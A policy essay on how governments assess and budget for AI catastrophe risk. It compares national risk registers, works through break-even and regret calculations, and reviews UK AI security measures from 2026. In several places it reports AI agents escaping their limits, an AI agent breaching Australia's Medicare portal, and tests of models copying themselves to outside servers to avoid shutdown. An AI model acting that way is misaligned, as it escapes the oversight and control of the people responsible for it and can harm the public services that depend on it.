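The OECD's *Country case study Ireland* describes how Ireland keeps emergency planning separate from its assessment of strategic risks. The defence department runs its own national risk assessment every three years, grouping risks as civil, technological, natural or transport, and the two assessments feed into each other. This is close to the British division between chronic and acute risks, and it raises the same question of which list would include a slow loss of control over AI that became an emergency. Ireland at least has a regular route from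 the strategic list to the emergency one.

According to the Westmeath Independent, the 2023 edition of the strategic list noted that Ireland does not have sole control over the most extreme risks it faces. This applies strongly to AI, because most of the companies building the leading models are foreign, even where they employ people in Dublin. A small country can do more about its dependence on AI than about how developers train it.

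### Who chooses the headings

Political leaders can shape an assessment by influencing what it covers, so they rarely need to alter a probability. Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, presented the 2026 threat assessment to Congress in March. In the *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), she told a House committee that she was giving the agencies' views and not her own. However, Gabbard (2026) told the Senate that the assessment followed an existing structure of priorities, apparently the one in the president's National Security Strategy.

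Career analysts may have written every judgement freely under headings that the White House had chosen. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) describes a document that treats AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as components of national power, with China as the main competitor. AI is a major theme, but mostly as a tool rivals might use or a competition they might win. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the assessment covers AI in combat and in economic competition but leaves out disinformation. An outsider cannot tell whether the analysts thought disinformation had become less dangerous or whether it did not fit under the headings.

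RAND's researchers organised their assessment around the six hazards that Congress named in the Act, including AI. Choosing those hazards was also a political decision, but it was useful because legislators required an assessment without controlling its conclusions. British ministers could do the same by explicitly asking for an assessment of loss of control.

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issue the country's emergency plan. The 2025 version, published by Xinhua as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security incidents. Accidents include cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents. The definition does not name AI, but it ends with a word meaning "and others", so officials could presumably handle an AI emergency under it. Because cyber incidents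 count as accidents, officials might not have to establish first whether anyone intended the harm.

The Chinese plan tells officials to apply "bottom-line thinking" and "extreme-case thinking", which means preparing for the worst. British officials first exclude highly unlikely variations of a scenario. The Chinese instruction would make it easier to plan for a severe AI scenario, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend on it.

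Chinese officials set out the risks of AI in more detail in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its second version was released on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, describes this version as a move from a fixed list of risks to managing AI over its whole life cycle. The first version came from a cybersecurity standards committee. It is sensible for such a committee to write technical rules, but this arrangement separates the detailed thinking about AI from the plan for emergencies, much as in Britain.

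The European Union does not yet have a risk ranking to compare. The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) states that the EU lacks an integrated assessment of risks, threats and their knock-on effects. A background study, summarised in PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*, examines 47 risks, including improbable events with severe effects. The Commission planned a comprehensive assessment for 2026. If that assessment includes AI, it will have to reconcile the views of countries that name AI as a strategic risk, as Ireland does, with those of countries that treat it as a background trend.

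## Deciding without an agreed probability

Governments that will not estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Ministers can often do this without agreeing on the probability, because they only need to know whether it is high enough to justify the spending.

### The break-even probability

Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs £100 million and would halve the damage from an AI disaster that would otherwise cost £50 billion. The measure saves £25 billion if the disaster happens and nothing if it does not. If *C* is the cost, *L* the loss and *e* the share of the loss that the measure prevents, it pays for itself on average when the chance of disaster is above

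$$p^*=\frac{C}{eL}=\frac{0.1}{0.5\times 50}=0.4\ \text{per cent}$$

Ministers who put the probability at 1 per cent and 20 per cent should both support the measure, while a minister who puts it at 0.1 per cent should oppose it. The first two do not need to settle their twentyfold disagreement, so the chair can concentrate on asking the third what evidence would raise their estimate to 0.4 per cent.

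To halve a £50 billion loss, the minister who puts its probability at 1 per cent should be willing to spend up to £250 million, and the minister who puts it at 20 per cent up to £5 billion. Both would therefore support spending £100 million, but they would disagree about any amount between £250 million and £5 billion.

The value of *e* is often the least certain number. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the measure will work as designed, the break-even probability rises to 4 per cent, and the minister who puts the probability of disaster at 1 per cent should now oppose the measure. The same happens if the disaster would cost £5 billion instead of £50 billion. The measure also has to compete with other uses of the money. If £100 million of flood defences would reliably prevent £500 million of damage, the AI measure has to save £500 million on average to match them, which requires a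 2 per cent chance of disaster.

An average also treats a loss the country could absorb the same way as one it could never recover from, and many people would pay extra to avoid an unrecoverable loss. But a Treasury that funded every measure with a tiny break-even probability would soon run out of money, since anyone can lower the threshold by imagining a bigger disaster.

A minister who thinks self-improving AI is a fantasy could still vote to fund AI testing and cyber defence, because there are estimates of what ordinary cyberattacks cost. SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025) cites government research that puts the cost of significant cyberattacks at about £14.7 billion a year. It also cites an estimate by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, that an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily add over £30 billion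 to government borrowing. The Budget and the last spending review together provided £700 million for AI testing and cyber defence. That spending would pay for itself if it prevented 5 per cent of one year's ordinary losses, even if no national disaster occurred. Preventing that much is not guaranteed, because some of the money will protect councils and schools, whose losses may be a small part of the total.

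### Choosing across scenarios

The break-even test still requires each minister to have a probability in mind. In robust decision-making, a method that researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, analysts leave the question of likelihood until later. They first run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails badly. They then ask the decision-makers whether those conditions are plausible enough to guard against. The aim is a policy that performs acceptably in nearly all the futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

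A simpler relative of the method is to minimise regret. The regret of a policy in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result that any available policy would have achieved there. In the table below, the invented figures are total losses in billions of pounds, including the cost of the policy itself:

| Policy | AI progress stalls | AI-assisted attacks surge | An AI agent escapes control | Largest regret |
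|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Fund a response programme | 1 | 9 | 30 | 10 |
| License all advanced AI strictly | 15 | 22 | 20 | 15 |

The response programme has the smallest regret, although strict licensing does better if an agent escapes and doing nothing does better if AI stalls. The programme also has the lowest expected loss whether a minister gives the escape a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance, provided that the minister is no more than about 91 per cent sure that AI will stall.

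The regret rule takes no account of probability, which makes it fragile. If the response programme left losses of £36 billion after an escape instead of £30 billion, its largest regret would be £16 billion and the rule would favour licensing. If somebody added a scenario in which AI killed everyone, that scenario would decide the outcome, however improbable it was. Ministers would then have to argue about likelihood again to decide which scenarios belong in the table.

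If officials leave scenarios out, a policy can pass every test and still fail when AI advances faster than they described.

### Preparing for shared consequences

Ministers can also avoid the argument by paying for things that would help in many emergencies, such as paper records for hospitals. The Cabinet Office already does some of its planning this way. It turns the register's worst cases into National Resilience Planning Assumptions and checks 23 response capabilities against them. Its review of local emergency teams covers areas including evacuation, telecommunications, water supply and excess deaths.

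Generic plans depend on help being available from somewhere else. If a storm cuts off one county, its neighbours can send generators and staff. If hospitals, banks and power companies in every county use the same AI model, they could all lose it in the same hour and have nobody to borrow from. The Cabinet Office warned in October 2026 that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Generic plans would therefore cover mild and moderate cases well, but an incident that spread everywhere at once would probably overwhelm them.

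### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is an observation that ministers agree beforehand will start a particular response. Flood planners use them. The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames estuary sets out which defences to build as the sea rises. Staff monitor indicators such as sea level to decide when to build them, so work can start without a correct prediction of the sea level in 2100. In 2023 the agency decided to raise the river walls upstream of the Thames Barrier by 2050, 15 years earlier than planned.

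For AI, a trigger could be a capability, such as a model copying itself to an outside server without help in AISI's tests, or an incident, such as an agent disrupting a hospital. A trigger has an advantage over ordinary evidence because people can agree on it without changing their minds about the forecast. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, even learning whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would barely have narrowed the gap between sceptics and worried participants. Both groups could still have agreed to a plan for that event, and the sceptics would have expected the plan to cost nothing.

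Measurement errors can make a trigger go off at the wrong time. If METR's time horizons were wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler thought possible, a trigger set at 100 hours might go off when the true figure was 43 hours, or not until it was 230. AISI also cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself, so the capability might exist for months before any official could measure it.

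Ministers can also move the threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Members of the EU's single currency agreed in the 1990s to keep government deficits below 3 per cent of national income or face penalties. France and Germany both broke the limit, and in November 2003 the EU's finance ministers declined to take the next step towards penalising them. Governments loosened the rules in 2005. An AI trigger would face similar pressure, because a minister would have to restrict a valuable product based on a test result that its developer would probably dispute.

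The hardest problem is time. If a capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *m* months to put in place, ministers have to set the trigger at

$$\text{trigger level}=\frac{\text{dangerous level}}{2^{m/d}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours and that a new law takes 18 months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow 32-fold in that time, so work on the law would have to start when the horizon reached about 31 hours. Public models had already reached up to 27 hours in November 2026. If officials also discovered the capability three months late, the trigger would have to be below 18 hours, which models have already passed. With a doubling time of seven months, the figure in the annex to the official 2026 scenarios, and without the delay in discovery, the trigger could be as high as 168 hours.

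A trigger still depends on a forecast, because somebody has to estimate how fast AI is improving. Ministers can make that estimate matter much less by taking powers before they need them. If the law already existed and officials needed only a month to apply it, the trigger could be about 825 hours at the faster rate and about 906 at the slower one. Legislating early could save a year or more. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, entered Parliament in November 2025 and was still not law at the end of November 2026.

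### The measures of autumn 2026

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced a package of measures on 12 October 2026 in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Two further steps followed, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill a week later and the Budget funding announced in November. These measures depend on the contested forecasts to different degrees:

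| Measure | What makes it worthwhile | Dependence on the disputed forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Using frontier AI to find flaws in government systems | Attackers exploit such flaws already | None |
| Reporting serious AI incidents and near misses | Organisations notice incidents and know which to report | None, and the reports would improve forecasts |
| Planning for incidents with autonomous AI agents | Agents continue to escape their limits | Low for a basic plan, high for a large one |
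| New powers over AI developers in the Bill | Essential services rely on models that developers might not fix voluntarily | Moderate |
| The Budget's £500 million | Mostly ordinary cyber defence | Low, though AI testing is worth more if progress is fast |

The search for flaws has produced the clearest results so far. Two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Narayan also credited a central monitoring service with cutting the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The number of repaired flaws does not show how many attacks the repairs prevented, but faster repairs give attackers less time to use a flaw, whether they are people or AI agents.

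Nobody has to believe in superintelligence to support incident planning, because the escapes of summer 2026 are a precedent. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* that the minister thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack similar to a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems. On the probability yardstick, "likely" means at least 55 per cent. The disputed forecasts matter for the plan's design. A team that expects one agent in one network needs a few specialists on call, while a team that expects thousands of copies in several countries needs agreements with foreign governments and cloud companies, which take much longer to arrange.

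Reporting near misses would help settle arguments as well as prevent accidents. If companies reported 300 escapes and none became an emergency, officials could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 escapes of that kind become emergencies. This limit would apply only to agents like those in the reports, and later agents will be more capable. It would still be better than the guesses available in 2026, when officials had no count of escapes.

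The reports may arrive too late or not at all. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" AI and how the government defined an incident. She also said that an OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. Palo Alto Networks sells the kind of monitoring she recommends, but the Australian delay supports her point. The Bill's 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks will not help if nobody has noticed the intrusion.

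The most disputed measure is the change to the Bill. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause goes much further, letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could fall under the law simply because an energy company used its model. Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it.

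The powers could delay model releases. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Those figures predate the clause, so they cannot show its effect. Longer delays would work against the first measure in the table, because government teams need the best models to find flaws before attackers do.

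The time calculation is a good argument for taking the powers early, and Smith's objection is a good argument for limiting them. Parliament could do both by writing the trigger into the regulations, making the strongest powers available only after a defined test result or incident. Ministers would lose some flexibility and find it harder to move the threshold later.

Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that some peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, including an AI "kill switch". In the view Kelly reports, the other half of the problem is that British firms rely too heavily on foreign technology. The Civil Contingencies Act already lets ministers make emergency regulations in the most serious emergencies, and a review of the Act is due to report in March 2027. Holding a shutdown power has few drawbacks,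 but using it could do great harm, especially if a false alarm led ministers to cut off a model that hospitals needed. The power would work best alongside the paper records and spare staff that generic planning provides.

The October package does not limit how fast companies develop AI, which is probably why ministers could agree on it quickly. A minister who puts the danger at 20 per cent would think the package falls far short of what the country needs, and the AI Cabinet Committee will have to deal with that disagreement about scale.

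### Whether a listed risk gets prepared for

Pandemic influenza is the best test of whether the register affects spending, because officials ranked pandemics at the top from 2005. The listing clearly affected what officials bought, and they bought for the influenza scenario it described. According to the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, the health department bought £424 million of the antiviral drug Tamiflu and £136 million of a similar drug, Relenza, between 2006 and 2013. Neither works against coronaviruses. The government also stockpiled protective equipment for an influenza pandemic. In June 2019 advisers recommended adding gowns, but the stockpile still had none when Covid-19 arrived.

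Exercises had less effect. In October 2016 the government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic, the highest-ranked risk on the list, in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. Its organisers concluded that the country's preparations were "not sufficient". The Covid-19 Inquiry found that by June 2020 officials had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Part of the reason was that planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union took staff away from pandemic preparation. The National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time posts to the no-deal work.

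Cyberattacks have also been on the public register since the first edition in 2008, which called them electronic attacks. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that independent assessors had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical government IT systems, and that departments did not know how vulnerable at least 228 older systems were. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came 22 months after that report.

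The Cabinet Office gives a more encouraging account of the past year in its implementation report of July 2026. It describes Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, which took three main days and involved the devolved governments and local responders. Early findings from the exercise informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. A dedicated team also challenged the government's assessment of its own response capabilities for the first time, and the Cabinet Office piloted independent panels to examine plans for the worst crises. Checks like these were missing before Covid-19.

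The implementation report lists actions, though, and readers cannot check how well they worked. The capabilities assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office mentions "systemic findings" without publishing them. The report on PEGASUS was not due until the winter of 2026, so nobody outside government could yet count how many of its recommendations officials had carried out. The Cabinet Office also does not identify any budget that rose because a risk's score rose.

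The register's effect is also difficult to separate from that of recent disasters. Pandemics had been at the top of the list for 15 years before Covid-19, but the largest exercise came after it. The next large exercise, planned for 2027 at a time of war in Ukraine and the Middle East, will rehearse the defence of the UK itself. AI safety received new money in both September and November 2026, although AI had never had a public score. The summer's escapes and the warnings of company scientists seem to have done more to release that money than any entry in the register.

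A score might still help with the planning that follows an announcement, because the owner of a scored risk has a worst case to plan against and assessors can check the plan. The Cabinet Office says it uses the classified assessment to plan for risks such as flooding, pandemics, terror attacks and armed conflict. It is reviewing the assessment's method, including whether to use several scenarios for each risk, and will apply the results from 2027. The implementation report mentions no exercise built around AI. An exercise in which hospitals, banks and councils had to work for three days without a widely used AI model would cost little, and the participants would not have to agree on how likely such an outage was.
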